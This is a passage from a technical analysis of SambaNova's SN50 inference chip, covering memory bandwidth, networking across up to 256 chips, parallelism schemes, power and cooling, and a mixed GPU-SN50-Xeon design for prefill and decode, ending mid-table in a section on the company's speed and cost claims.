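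The true MBU could be lower still. MiniMax M2.7 comes with three small modules that can propose tokens for speculative decoding, and SambaNova did not say whether the test used them. If it did, the chips made fewer passes and read less data than the calculation assumes. But the reduction would be smaller than in a model without experts, because different tokens usually need different experts, and the chips may have to read almost four times as many to check four tokens at once.

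The rack slows down as contexts get longer, with SambaNova reporting up to 850 tokens per second for short contexts and more than 450 for long ones. The formula predicts such a drop, since at 100,000 tokens the KV cache would take up 25 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights the model reads per token. Context length may also explain why the company has published both 763 and 850 tokens per second for this model. Jon Peddie Research attributes the higher figure to continued optimization, but the test that produced 763 used 10,000 input tokens, and the extra cache alone could account for the difference.

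### Llama 3.3 at 895 tokens per second

SambaNova's launch claim of a fivefold speed advantage rests on a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In a footnote, the company put the SN50's top speed at 895 tokens per second with 8-bit numbers, against 184 for the B200. It did not say how many SN50s this took. Llama 3.3 has no experts, so the chips need all 70 billion weights for every token. The required bandwidth is

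70 GB × 895 = 63 TB per second,

without the KV cache, which adds less than 1% for a conversation as short as the one in the footnote. This is the full HBM bandwidth of just over 34 SN50s, more than two racks. As with MiniMax M2.7, this is a calculation from public figures, and SambaNova has not confirmed how it reached the speed.

SambaNova may have used, or assumed, a larger system. No real system has an MBU of 100%, so 34 chips would not be enough. It would take 44 chips at the 78% of the 2024 experiment, about 68 at 50%, and about 114 at the 30% of the MiniMax test. All of these are below the SN50's limit of 256, but splitting each layer of a 70-billion-weight model across so many chips would leave each chip very little work between exchanges of data. The Next Platform describes SambaNova's performance curve for this model as modelled, so the system may never have been built.

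If the figure comes from a single rack, speculative decoding seems the most natural explanation for the speed. If the large model accepted three tokens per pass, 895 tokens per second would require 298 passes and 21 terabytes of memory reads per second, an MBU of 71% on 16 chips. At an MBU of 50%, the model would have to accept more than four tokens per pass. The draft model's own reads would raise these requirements somewhat. But GPUs can use draft models too, so part of the fivefold advantage could then come from software that also works on Nvidia's chips.

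Keeping weights in SRAM is a less likely explanation. Sixteen chips can hold at most a tenth of the model in SRAM, which would reduce the reading from HBM by no more than a tenth. Holding all 70 gigabytes would take at least 163 chips, even if the SRAM held nothing else. But 163 chips have 300 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, so they could reach 895 tokens per second by reading the weights from HBM at an MBU of only 21%.

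### The choice of HBM2E

The SN50's memory is old for a chip that came out in 2026. The Next Platform describes it as a step back from the HBM3 in the SN40L, although SambaNova's product page lists HBM2E for both chips. Nvidia's current GPUs have several times as much bandwidth:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | SN50s needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN50 | HBM2E | 1.84 TB/s | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | HBM3E | 8 TB/s | 4.3 |
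| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | About 22 TB/s | 12 |

The Rubin figure is for eight stacks of memory chips. According to Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*, one Micron stack for this platform provides more than 2.8 terabytes per second, 50% more than an entire SN50. According to Design & Reuse, Samsung advertises up to 3.3 terabytes per second for its own HBM4.

Rodrigo Liang, SambaNova's chief executive, gives two reasons for using HBM2E instead of newer memory. He told The Next Platform that the SN50 overlaps computation with communication, so more computing power and a faster network make the newest memory unnecessary. He also said that with HBM2E "we don't suffer from the congested supply chains on HBM3E".

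Overlap can keep the memory busy while the chips calculate and exchange data, but it cannot make the memory faster. Even with an MBU of 100%, an SN50 would read useful data no faster than a B200 with an MBU of 23%. SambaNova can, however, connect more chips, each with its own bandwidth. That can give one user a high speed if the network keeps up, which is why Liang's argument depends heavily on the network.

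But adding chips does not improve throughput per chip. When agents have long histories, most of the data read from memory is KV cache, which users cannot share. With a history of 70,000 tokens, typical of the coding agents that Yuan and colleagues measured, generating each token with MiniMax M2.7 requires reading about 18 gigabytes of cache. One SN50 could then produce at most about 100 tokens per second across all its users, and one B200 about 450. Storing the caches as 8-bit numbers would double both figures. The SN50 can still be cheaper per token, but only if it costs much less to buy and run than a B200, or if GPUs waste far more of their bandwidth than it does.

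Liang's point about supply is stronger, at least for now. Patel and Singh cite an analysis by the International Energy Agency, which expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Micron has already sold all the memory it will make in 2026, according to Borecraft. A small company that wanted HBM3E or HBM4 would have to compete for it with Nvidia, which can place much larger orders.

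But ServeTheHome calls SambaNova's choice of HBM2E "quite dated" and expects it to become a problem because production is already winding down. Samsung reportedly began to withdraw in April 2025. Tsai and Li's *Samsung reportedly exits HBM2E under Chinese price offensive* attributes this to Samsung shifting resources to HBM3E and HBM4, and SamMobile (2025) adds that Samsung expected Chinese manufacturers to undercut it. A Chinese supplier might be awkward for SambaNova, whose customers include US national laboratories.

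SambaNova could instead buy several years' supply of HBM2E before production ends, but it would have to pay for the memory long before it knew how many chips it could sell. Moving to newer memory would mean redesigning part of the SN50, because the circuits that control the HBM are built into the chip. Existing stocks may well be enough for the first few hundred racks. The risk is greater if the SN50 sells well, since SambaNova would then need large amounts of HBM2E just as it becomes hard to buy.

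## Connecting up to 256 chips

Because each SN50 has slow memory, SambaNova has to combine many of them to run a large model fast. Large models also need several chips to hold their weights. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes as 8-bit numbers, so holding them in HBM takes at least 11 SN50s. To produce each token, the chips have to exchange intermediate results in every layer, and faster memory does not shorten those exchanges. The SN40L could spread a model over at most 16 chips, according to SambaNova, while the SN50 can use up to 256.

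### From one node to 16 racks

The smallest unit is the node, a server with eight SN50s. Each chip has seven Ethernet links, one to each of the others, so data inside the node never has to pass through a switch. Each link carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second in each direction. Connecting every pair directly takes 28 links for eight chips but would take 32,640 for 256, with 255 ports on each chip.

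Each chip has two more 800-gigabit ports, which connect it to other nodes through switches. In SambaNova's example, 64 chips in eight nodes share two switches with 64 ports each. Every chip has one link to each switch, which uses all the switch ports, so a larger group needs more switches. Engineers call the links inside and between nodes the scale-up network, which lets many chips run one copy of a model.

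A separate scale-out network joins larger groups that each run their own copy of the model. It also carries KV caches from GPUs when they handle prefill. Each chip has a 400-gigabit connection to this network, which uses RoCE, a protocol for writing directly into another machine's memory over Ethernet.

| Connection | Links per chip | Bandwidth per chip in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a node | Seven at 800 gigabits | 700 GB/s |
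| Between nodes | Two at 800 gigabits | 200 GB/s |
| Between groups | One at 400 gigabits | 50 GB/s |

SambaNova's own figure of 2 terabytes per second per chip includes traffic in both directions over ten 800-gigabit ports, although its description of the network accounts for only nine. Either way, a chip can exchange data within its node 3.5 times as fast as with all other nodes combined, so it matters a lot how the software divides a model among the nodes.

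A SambaRack SN50 contains two nodes, and 16 racks hold the full 256 chips. The Next Platform calls 256 the theoretical maximum for one copy of a model, although a single network can include up to 2,048 chips. Those 2,048 chips could run eight copies of a very large model, which would serve more users but would not give any one user faster answers.

Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. Each has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so together they have 576 terabytes per second, compared with 471 for 256 SN50s.

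SambaNova's product page *SambaRack* lists a minimum deployment of 16 racks of chips, four racks of scale-up networking equipment and one spare rack. The spare is useful because a chip may hold part of a model that no other chip has, so one failure can stop the whole model. Customers who also need the scale-out network, including those who use GPUs for prefill, need two more racks, for a total of 23. That is a large first purchase for a customer who has only seen the SN50 run MiniMax M2.7 on a single rack.

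### Splitting each layer among the chips

In tensor parallelism, every chip works on every token, but each holds only a slice of each large matrix. Suppose eight chips share a simple feed-forward network with one expanding and one shrinking matrix. Each chip holds an eighth of the first matrix's columns, so it calculates an eighth of the expanded list. It applies the nonlinear function to its part and multiplies the result by the matching rows of the second matrix. In symbols, the final result is

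y = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂ + … + f(xA₈)B₈,

where x is the input, f is the nonlinear function, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the slices on chip i. Each chip can calculate one term of this sum without any data from the others. But the next step of the model needs the total, so the chips have to add up their eight lists. Attention works in a similar way. Each chip handles some of the attention heads, and the chips add up their results after the projection. This usually means two exchanges per layer.

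Engineers call such an exchange an all-reduce. It can take place in two steps:

1. **Reduce-scatter.** Each chip takes charge of an eighth of the list. The others send it their values for that part, and it adds them up.
2. **All-gather.** Each chip sends its finished eighth to all the others, so that every chip has the complete list.

When the chips decode for one user, these messages are tiny. With the 8-kilobyte lists of Llama 3.1 8B, each chip sends every other chip 1 kilobyte per step, which takes about 0.01 microseconds over a link. The fixed delay of sending and receiving any message is much longer. The fourfold increase in network bandwidth that SambaNova advertised therefore does little for a single user, who benefits much more from short delays. If MiniMax M2.7 needs two exchanges in each of its 62 layers, a speed of 800 tokens per second requires about 99,000 exchanges per second.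 That leaves only about 10 microseconds for each exchange and the reading and arithmetic that go with it.

Bandwidth matters in prefill. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each exchange involves 80 megabytes and takes at least 0.2 milliseconds inside a node. Each layer needs two exchanges, which take 0.4 milliseconds, and its arithmetic takes about 0.34 milliseconds at the chips' peak 16-bit speed. Doing one after the other would take 0.74 milliseconds per layer, but the chips can reduce this to as little as 0.4 milliseconds by sending one tile of results while they calculate the next. On the SN50, these results can go from one chip's SRAM to another's without passing through HBM.

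SambaNova measured this overlap on real chips in a matrix multiplication test, which it presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The SN50s reached at least 70% of their peak arithmetic speed on one node, one rack and two racks. On 32 chips, the communication overlapped completely with the calculation. The network between nodes can therefore keep up with this kind of work, despite its lower bandwidth. The result is good evidence for prefill and large batches, but much weaker evidence for decode with a few users.

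GPUs can also overlap work in this way, although ServeTheHome writes that they cannot. DeepSeek, for example, splits each batch in two when it runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, so that the GPUs calculate for one half while they exchange data for the other. This takes careful programming, and each batch has to be big enough to split.

Operators can choose how many chips share a model. SemiAnalysis measured about 800 tokens per second for MiniMax M2.7 with all 16 chips of the rack running one copy of the model. SambaNova reports that SemiAnalysis also tried two groups of eight chips, each running its own copy, and that a user then received about 400 tokens per second. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra chips, because the slower arrangement also served more users at once, which slows each of them down.

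Going beyond one rack would probably help this model very little. Doubling to 32 chips would cut the time to read a layer's weights from 6 microseconds to 3. If everything else took as long as before, the whole layer would take 17 microseconds instead of 20, and the user would receive about 940 tokens per second, an 18% gain. Larger models have more to read in each layer, so they can make better use of additional chips.

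### Placing experts on different chips

Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, in which each chip holds complete experts instead of slices of all of them. In most layers of DeepSeek-R1, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. With 64 chips, each chip can hold four of a layer's experts. The chips send each token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its experts, a step called dispatch. After running the experts, the chips send back the results and add them up, which is called combine.

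For a single user, this arrangement wastes most of the system, because at most eight of the 64 chips receive work from the router. It makes sense when many users share the model, because nearly every expert then has a batch of tokens to process. Expert parallelism therefore mainly raises throughput, while tensor parallelism mainly raises the speed for one user. A large system can combine the two.

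The SN50 supports two ways of sending tokens to the experts that the router picks.

With **all-to-all**, each chip waits for the router, groups its tokens by destination and sends them only to the chips that need them. This minimizes traffic but spreads it unevenly. If many tokens are routed to experts on the same chip, that chip receives far more data than the others, which may have to wait for it.

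With **broadcast-and-filter**, each chip sends all its tokens to every other chip, and the receiving chips discard what they don't need. The traffic is even and predictable, which suits a chip whose compiler plans in advance. The transfer can also start while the router is still calculating. However, this method sends more data than necessary. With 64 chips, each token goes to 63 others, although at most eight chips need it.

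For moderate batches, broadcasting every token's list to every chip adds little time. Suppose 256 users share DeepSeek-R1 on 64 chips. Each token's list has 7,168 numbers and takes up 7 kilobytes at 8 bits per number. If every chip receives all 256 lists, most of them through its two links to the switches, the transfer takes about 8 microseconds. Reading four experts from HBM takes about 96 microseconds, so the chip can receive the extra data while it reads weights. With around 3,000 users, the broadcast would take as long as the reading, and all-to-all would probably be the better choice.

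SambaNova says that in a 64-chip configuration with expert parallelism, more than 70% of the bandwidth went to loading experts. ServeTheHome puts the figure for the DeepSeek example at close to 80%. SambaNova does not say whether it measured its figure. At the end of July, it still described expert parallelism on 64 and 256 chips as something larger systems would make possible, so the figure may be a projection.

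### What each doubling buys one user

SambaNova's projections for DeepSeek-R1 show how it expects larger systems to perform. The company modelled requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and also projected the MBU, the useful share of memory bandwidth:

| Chips | Tokens per second per user | MBU | Gain in speed from doubling | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 51% | | 5 seconds |
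| 128 | 300 | 44% | 50% | 3.3 seconds |
| 256 | 500 | 45% | 67% | 2 seconds |

Going from 64 to 128 chips saves the user 1.7 seconds, and going from 128 to 256 saves another 1.3 seconds. With four times as many chips, the user gets answers 2.5 times as fast. The second doubling brings a larger percentage gain than the first, which is odd because the returns from adding chips normally shrink.

Part of the explanation may be that the three systems serve different numbers of users. On 64 chips, an MBU of 51% means the chips read about 60 terabytes of useful data per second. If each user receives one token per pass through the model, the chips read 300 gigabytes per pass. A single user's token needs only about 37 billion of DeepSeek-R1's weights, or 37 gigabytes. Most of the rest must be for other users, whose tokens need different experts. The same calculation gives about 345 gigabytes for 128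 chips and 420 for 256, so the larger systems probably serve more users at once.

An operator with 256 chips could connect them as one group that gives each user 500 tokens per second, or as four groups of 64 that give each user 200. The single group is better for agents that need fast answers. Which option produces more tokens in total depends on how many users each group serves, a number missing from SambaNova's projections.

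The projections also go far beyond what SambaNova has measured. The matrix multiplication test used up to 32 chips, and the MiniMax runs, which involved a complete model, used 16. In July 2026, SambaNova promised to show the SN50 scaling from 16 to 128 chips "over the coming months". *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company demonstrated the SN50 with Intel's GPUs over standard Ethernet at the Supercomputing conference in November. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the system used a SambaRack SN50 for decode but does not give the number of chips. Neither article describes the demonstration as a test of scaling. The most useful next evidence would be a measured run of DeepSeek-R1 on 64 chips, because it could be compared directly with the projection.

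### Power and cooling

SambaNova says a SambaRack SN50 draws roughly 20 kilowatts, and Tom's Hardware's *Sambanova introduces new AI accelerator, partners with Intel to deploy Xeon CPUs* reported the same figure at the launch. The Next Platform reports a maximum of 30 kilowatts, which operators can cap at 15 to 20 with what SambaNova calls a marginal loss of performance. Both accounts can be right if 20 kilowatts is the typical or capped level. A small loss is plausible for decode, which leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, but prefill would probably lose more performance. A 256-chip system would draw 320 kilowatts at the lower figure and 480 at the maximum, not counting the networking racks.

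The SN50's rack still needs about twice as much power as the previous SN40L rack, which SambaNova says needs 10 kilowatts. Memory bandwidth per chip is roughly the same, so the additional power mainly supports more arithmetic and a faster network.

Air cooling matters because many existing data centres can only take air-cooled equipment. Anthony reports that older telecom and colocation sites, where companies rent space for their own equipment, often have spare room and power but would need expensive alterations for liquid-cooled GPU racks. Anton McGonnell, a vice president at SambaNova, said that such racks can require reinforced floors and 120 to 250 kilowatts each, and that power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. Nvidia's newest GPUs, the Rubin generation, require liquid cooling, according to AI Infra Summit (2026). An operator with an air-cooled hall could therefore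 start using SN50s much sooner than liquid-cooled GPUs.

McGonnell works for a competitor of Nvidia, but the lower end of the range is realistic for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. At that figure, the two racks compare as follows:

| | SambaRack SN50 | Nvidia rack with Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Air | Liquid |
| Chips | 16 | 72 |
| Power per rack | 20 kW | 120 kW |
| Power per chip, including the rest of the rack | 1.25 kW | 1.7 kW |
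| Memory bandwidth per rack | 29.4 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt | 1.5 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The Nvidia rack uses six times as much power as SambaNova's, but only a third more per chip. It has more than three times the memory bandwidth per kilowatt. SambaNova claims that its rack generates more tokens per megawatt than any other air-cooled system, which excludes liquid-cooled racks like Nvidia's.

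The SN50 can make up the difference only if it uses its bandwidth much better. At an MBU of 45%, as in the 256-chip projection, it would read as much useful data per kilowatt as the Nvidia rack does at 14%. SambaNova argues that GPUs fall below 14% when many of them share a model. ServeTheHome reports that the company showed a chart at Hot Chips in which GPUs level off at around 30 terabytes per second of useful bandwidth, which would be an MBU of only 5% for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. But GPUs can do considerably better with large batches. The SN50 is therefore most competitive at sites that have floor space but can't install liquid cooling, and for services that give each user a very high speed. Nvidia's rack will probably produce more tokens at sites where total power is the main constraint and users accept moderate speeds.

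## Dividing the work between GPUs, SN50 chips and Intel processors

SambaNova now presents the SN50 mainly as part of a mixed system in which GPUs handle prefill, SN50s handle decode, and Intel processors coordinate the work and run the agent's tools. Engineers call the separation of prefill and decode "disaggregated inference." SambaNova and Intel published a joint design for such a system in April 2026, six weeks after they announced their collaboration.

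### From a plan to a signed agreement

In February, SambaNova described "a planned multi-year strategic collaboration" with Intel that it expected to cover the Xeon-based cloud, the combined hardware and the joint selling. It gave no deadlines and mentioned no commitment by Intel to buy or sell any systems. The investment was more definite, as Intel confirmed the same day that Intel Capital, its investment arm, was taking part in the funding round.

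On 8 April, SambaNova announced that it was standardizing "under a signed agreement" on Intel's Xeon 6 as the host processor for its RDUs. The host processor starts programs on the RDUs and supplies them with data. SambaNova's commitment to Xeon 6 is the clearest binding term in the companies' announcements. Intel (2026) also referred to the signed agreement, and both companies promised the complete system for the second half of 2026. Neither disclosed volumes, prices, the length of the agreement or whose GPUs the system would use.

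In February, Intel said that the collaboration "does not alter its path forward to competing in AI" and that it was still investing in GPU designs, software and systems. It described SambaNova's systems as an option for some customers "as Intel's GPU-based solutions come online", which suggests that SambaNova was partly filling a gap until Intel's own products were ready. Burke (2026), in *Intel Bets on Agentic AI Economics with SambaNova Partnership*, similarly interpreted the deal as making Xeon the foundation for inference without GPUs while Intel develops its own accelerators. Burke also expected Intel to revise its accelerator plans within months.

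### A coding agent's request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent uses MiniMax M2.7. The first prompt contains instructions and source code and is 10,000 tokens long. In the joint design, the work proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A Xeon processor receives the prompt, checks whether the system already has a KV cache for the beginning of it, and picks GPUs and SN50s with free capacity.
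2. The GPUs run prefill. They compute the keys and values for all 10,000 tokens.
3. The GPUs send this KV cache over the network to the SN50s.
4. The SN50s write the answer and add its keys and values to the cache. If the answer has 500 tokens and the SN50s write 800 tokens per second, this takes about 0.6 seconds. The answer ends with a command to run the program's tests.
5. A Xeon processor runs the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which faulty code can do no damage. Intel and SambaNova call a processor in this role an "action" CPU.
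6. The test results, perhaps 2,000 tokens, become new input for the model, and the cycle starts again.

The second round is harder than the first because the GPUs need the keys and values for all the earlier text, including the 500 tokens that the SN50s generated, to process the test results. If the GPUs have kept their copy of the cache, they only need to add the entries for those 500 tokens, but the cache then takes up memory in two places. If they have deleted it, either the SN50s have to send it back or the GPUs have to repeat the prefill. The SN50s could instead process the test results themselves. ServeTheHome reports that SambaNova assigns both prefill and "midfill" to the other chips, so presumably the GPUs also process the new text in later rounds.

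### Why the SN50s don't do everything

In July, SambaNova paired 16 SN50s with four of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. It cannot have added the GPUs because the SN50s lacked computing power. The SN50s have a combined peak of 51,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, more than six times that of the four GPUs, and decode leaves most of that capacity unused.

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share a chip, which is one good reason to split them. On the imaginary chip introduced earlier, a new prompt of 20,000 tokens takes 2 seconds of arithmetic. If the chip processes the prompt all at once, every other user's answer stops for those 2 seconds. Software can shorten the pauses by cutting the prompt into pieces and running a step of decode after each one, but the other users' answers still slow down. With separate machines for prefill and decode, a long prompt delays only the prompts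 queued behind it.

SambaNova's software is probably another reason to run prefill on GPUs. Its compiler works best with fixed sizes, and prompts vary widely in length. SambaNova's cloud took a long time to start answering long prompts without caching, which suggests that prefill was a weak point, at least on the older chips. Nvidia's GPUs have mature prefill software, and many customers already own them.

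The split requires a fixed amount of extra memory, because the GPUs and the SN50s each need the whole model. MiniMax M2.7's weights take up 229 gigabytes on the GPUs and another 229 on the SN50s.

### Sending the KV cache across the network

The transfer in step 3 takes

tokens × cache per token ÷ network speed.

MiniMax M2.7 has a cache of 0.254 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 2.54 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, which gives a transfer time of 51 milliseconds. The result depends a lot on the model:

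| Model | Cache per token | Transfer of 10,000 tokens | Transfer of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.328 MB | 66 ms | 0.66 s |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.254 MB | 51 ms | 0.51 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 MB | 14 ms | 0.14 s |

DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than the other two models but has the smallest cache, because it stores keys and values in compressed form. Real transfers take somewhat longer than these figures, since no network reaches its full speed.

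A delay of 51 milliseconds is short compared with the 0.6 seconds of decode, and most of it can overlap with the GPUs' computation. The GPUs finish the cache one layer at a time, so they can send each layer while they compute the next. For MiniMax M2.7, each layer's share of the cache is 41 megabytes, which takes 0.8 milliseconds to send. Four H200s at half their peak speed need about the same time to compute a layer, not counting attention. The link can therefore send layers roughly as fast as the GPUs finish them, and only the last layer's 0.8 milliseconds add to the wait. The system can also use several links at once, because every SN50 has its own 400-gigabit connection. If each of the four GPUs has one as well, the whole cache takes 13 milliseconds to send.

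The network becomes a problem mainly when the system has to move an agent's entire history. Moving the cache for 70,000 tokens over one link takes 0.36 seconds, so doing this in each of 40 rounds would add more than 14 seconds. Sending only the cache for the 2,000 new tokens takes 10 milliseconds per round, or 0.4 seconds in total. Keeping caches where the software will need them therefore matters more than having fast links.

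### Keeping both kinds of machine busy

An operator has to decide in advance how many GPUs and how many SN50s to install. Suppose a site's GPUs can read 50,000 new tokens per second and its SN50s can write 5,000. The two are in balance only if requests have ten times as many new input tokens as output tokens:

| Typical request | New input tokens | Output tokens | Requests per second | GPUs in use | SN50s in use |
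|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Question about a long new document | 20,000 | 500 | 2.5 | 100% | 25% |
| Agent with a cached history | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 100% |

If users switch from running agents to processing long documents, the bottleneck moves from the SN50s to the GPUs, and most of the SN50s' capacity goes unused.

Agents make the balance especially hard to predict, because the GPUs only process tokens that are not in the KV cache. If the share of cached tokens falls from 95% to 85%, both within the range that Yuan and colleagues measured, the GPUs have three times as many tokens to process, while the SN50s' work stays the same. SemiAnalysis notes that the share depends partly on how much storage the server has for caches. A site with too little cache storage could therefore run short of GPUs even if its number of users stays the same.

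Operators of GPU-only systems can also separate prefill from decode, and they can move a GPU from one job to the other when demand changes. A mixed system is less flexible because spare GPUs can help with decode but are slower at it than the SN50s, and spare SN50s can help with prefill only if SambaNova's software supports it for that model.

The two kinds of chip also need separate software. A new model has to run on both before customers can use it, so they must wait for whichever chip takes longer to support. The two sets of software must also store the cache in compatible ways, down to the number format. Four GPUs can each take two of MiniMax M2.7's eight key-value heads, but 16 SN50s have to share the eight, so the software must rearrange the cache during the transfer. vLLM helps because it can manage requests on both kinds of chip, and SambaNova says RDUs also work with SGLang, a similar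 program. Engineers still have to write and test the code specific to each chip.

### Three demonstrations in six months

SambaNova showed three versions of the mixed system in 2026:

| Month | Event | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Computex | Nvidia B200 | SN40L |
| July | RAISE Summit | Four Nvidia H200s | 16 SN50s |
| November | Supercomputing | Intel D-Series | SN50 |

The first, the June system, ran in a data centre of Vector Core Compute (VC2) and used the older SambaNova chip. According to SambaNova's *The First Disaggregated Inference Demo for AI Agents Is Live* (2026), it was twice as fast as a system with only B200s, a result that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis verified. Together AI, which sells access to open models, became the first commercial customer for this capacity. The result does not show whether the mixed system was cheaper per token.

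In June, SambaNova also set a target for the SN50 working with Nvidia's B300. The combination was to provide ten times the throughput, apparently compared with a GPU-only system, when running MiniMax M2.7 at 500 tokens per second per user. GPUs lose most of their throughput at such speeds, so the setting SambaNova chose suits the SN50.

The July version added the SN50, paired it with an older GPU, and reached up to 850 tokens per second. SambaNova notes that the SemiAnalysis benchmark later that month measured only decode. Users also wait for the prefill and the cache transfer, so a full test would report the time to first token and tokens per second with many users sending prompts of varying length. In early November, SambaNova and the server maker Supermicro announced that they would sell SN50 systems to work alongside Nvidia GPUs. *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (Nexithon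 Technologies, 2026) noted that combined benchmarks for that pairing were not yet public.

Intel's GPU appeared only in the third version. SambaNova published its own account, *The Air-Cooled Token Factory*, on 16 November. Peddie reports that the system uses an open software environment. The demonstration shows that the partners can replace Nvidia's GPUs with Intel's in this design. The resulting system's speed and cost depend heavily on the Intel chip.

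### How well Intel's GPU suits prefill

Intel gave the specifications of the D-Series, formerly known as Crescent Island, in October. Each card has up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a kind of memory common in laptops and phones, and a memory bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second. It can perform 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, draws 350 watts and works with air cooling.

This design is sensible for long prompts. Six cards match the peak arithmetic speed of the four H200s in the July demonstration, and draw 2.1 kilowatts instead of 2.8. One card can hold all of MiniMax M2.7 and have room for the caches of 14 agents with 70,000-token histories, so each card can work on its own prompts without exchanging results with other cards in every layer. At half its peak speed, a card would take 0.3 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt, plus the time for attention.

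The slow memory is a disadvantage for short additions. When an agent adds 1,000 tokens to a cached history, the arithmetic takes about 30 milliseconds at half speed. But together those tokens will use nearly all of the model's experts, so the card must read almost all of the weights, which takes about 150 milliseconds. Four H200s would take about 12 milliseconds to read them. An operator can process several agents' additions together so that the card reads the weights once for all of them, but each agent may then have to wait for the others.

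Intel also markets the D-Series for inference in general, not just prefill, including long contexts and many simultaneous users. Its memory bandwidth is more than 80% of an SN50's, so it is suited to decode too. The SN50 is much faster for a single user because its fast links let many chips share the work of each layer, and a standard PCIe card probably can't exchange data nearly as quickly. But customers who accept moderate speeds could run both phases on a server full of D-Series cards, without any SambaNova chips.

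Martin (2026) still called Intel's GPU "upcoming" in mid-October, in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*. This explains why a design that Intel helped develop ran on its main competitor's GPUs for so long.

### What each company gains

Intel benefits most directly from Xeon's fixed place in the system, but the number of host processors is small. If each node of eight SN50s has two host processors, the 10,000 SN50s that Supermicro initially plans for would need only 2,500.

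The processors that run tools are a bigger opportunity. The agent in the earlier example needs a CPU for 100 seconds per task, which is a fifth of a 500-second task but half of one that faster decode has cut to 200 seconds. A service running 1,000 agents at once then needs enough CPUs for 500 tools at a time instead of 200. Each task still needs the same amount of CPU time, so total demand for CPUs rises only if users start more tasks, which faster agents will probably lead them to do.

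SambaNova says it measured Xeon 6 compiling code more than 50% faster than Arm-based server processors. This comparison matters more to Intel, which competes with Nvidia's Arm-based server CPUs, than to the user. If the agent above spent all 100 seconds of tool time compiling, a 50% faster processor would save 33 of the 200 seconds. Most agents also search, read files and wait for other services, so the typical saving would be smaller. Compatibility is the stronger argument for Xeon, since a lot of business software already runs on x86, the processor family Xeon belongs to.

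Intel also gets a fast decode chip to offer while its own accelerators catch up. ServeTheHome even says that progress on the SN50 is now material for Intel too. SambaNova gains access to Intel's customers and a GPU supplier other than Nvidia. The risk is that Intel would need SambaNova less if one of Intel's own GPUs became good at fast decode. SambaNova has partly protected itself by making its chips work with Nvidia's GPUs as well.

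### From replacing GPUs to adding to them

In February, SambaNova offered customers "a powerful alternative to GPU-centric solutions", and Intel's data-centre chief, Kevork Kechichian, also spoke of organizations looking for GPU alternatives. The same announcement mentioned data centres that would combine Intel GPUs with SambaNova systems, so the idea of a mixed system was not entirely new in April. But the emphasis had changed by July, when SambaNova was telling companies that they could keep their H200s for prefill and buy SN50s for decode. Jon Peddie Research describes this as extending the useful life of GPUs that customers already own.

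Dividing the work makes the SN50 easier to sell, because a customer with several thousand Nvidia GPUs will not discard them for a chip from a small company but may well try a few racks beside them. If the GPUs spend 80% of their time on decode, moving that work to SN50s lets them process five times as many prompts, as long as there are enough SN50s to generate the answers. Both the SN50 and many older GPU servers use air cooling, so they can share a hall. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and SambaNova team up on heterogenous AI inference platform* notes that the joint system fits data centres that can supply 30 kilowatts, which includes the vast majority of those that businesses run.

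The change also weakens SambaNova's original argument about cost. The company's February claim compared an SN50 with a GPU, but the owner of a mixed system has to pay for both. Prefill adds little cost for a buyer who already has idle or ageing GPUs. A buyer without any has to purchase GPUs, SN50s and the network between them, so the relevant comparison is between the price of the whole system and that of a GPU-only one.

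SambaNova also has competitors in supplying chips for decode. Zuhair, writing for the technology site Wccftech, compares SambaNova's partnership with Intel to Nvidia's deal with Groq, a maker of inference chips that rely on SRAM. Nvidia now offers Groq's chips in racks alongside its Rubin GPUs, and said in August that these racks were already in production, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD has partnered with Cerebras, whose chips are the size of a whole silicon wafer. In SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026), a Cerebras executive claims five times higher throughput for that combination.

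Nvidia's offer is the more serious threat, because customers can get both halves of the system and the software from one supplier. But Rubin GPUs need liquid cooling. SambaNova's best prospects are therefore companies that own older, air-cooled Nvidia GPUs and want faster answers without rebuilding their data centres. Once Intel's D-Series is available in quantity, it could add customers who have no GPUs yet and want to avoid Nvidia.

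## Testing the claims of speed and cost

At launch, SambaNova claimed that the SN50 is five times as fast as competing chips and runs AI agents at a third of the cost of GPUs. Tests in July 2026 support the speed claim, at least against GPUs running ordinary software. The cost claim is much weaker because SambaNova derived it from throughput and has not published a price.

SambaNova used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open benchmark, for the GPU side of both comparisons. For each model and chip, SemiAnalysis tries many settings, from one user to hundreds at once, and records interactivity and throughput per chip. According to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a full run uses close to 1,000 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. SemiAnalysis also tests each system on school maths problems, because a misconfigured server can be fast but give wrong answers.

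### What SambaNova compared

The details are in two footnotes to SambaNova's announcement:

| Claim | What SambaNova compared | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
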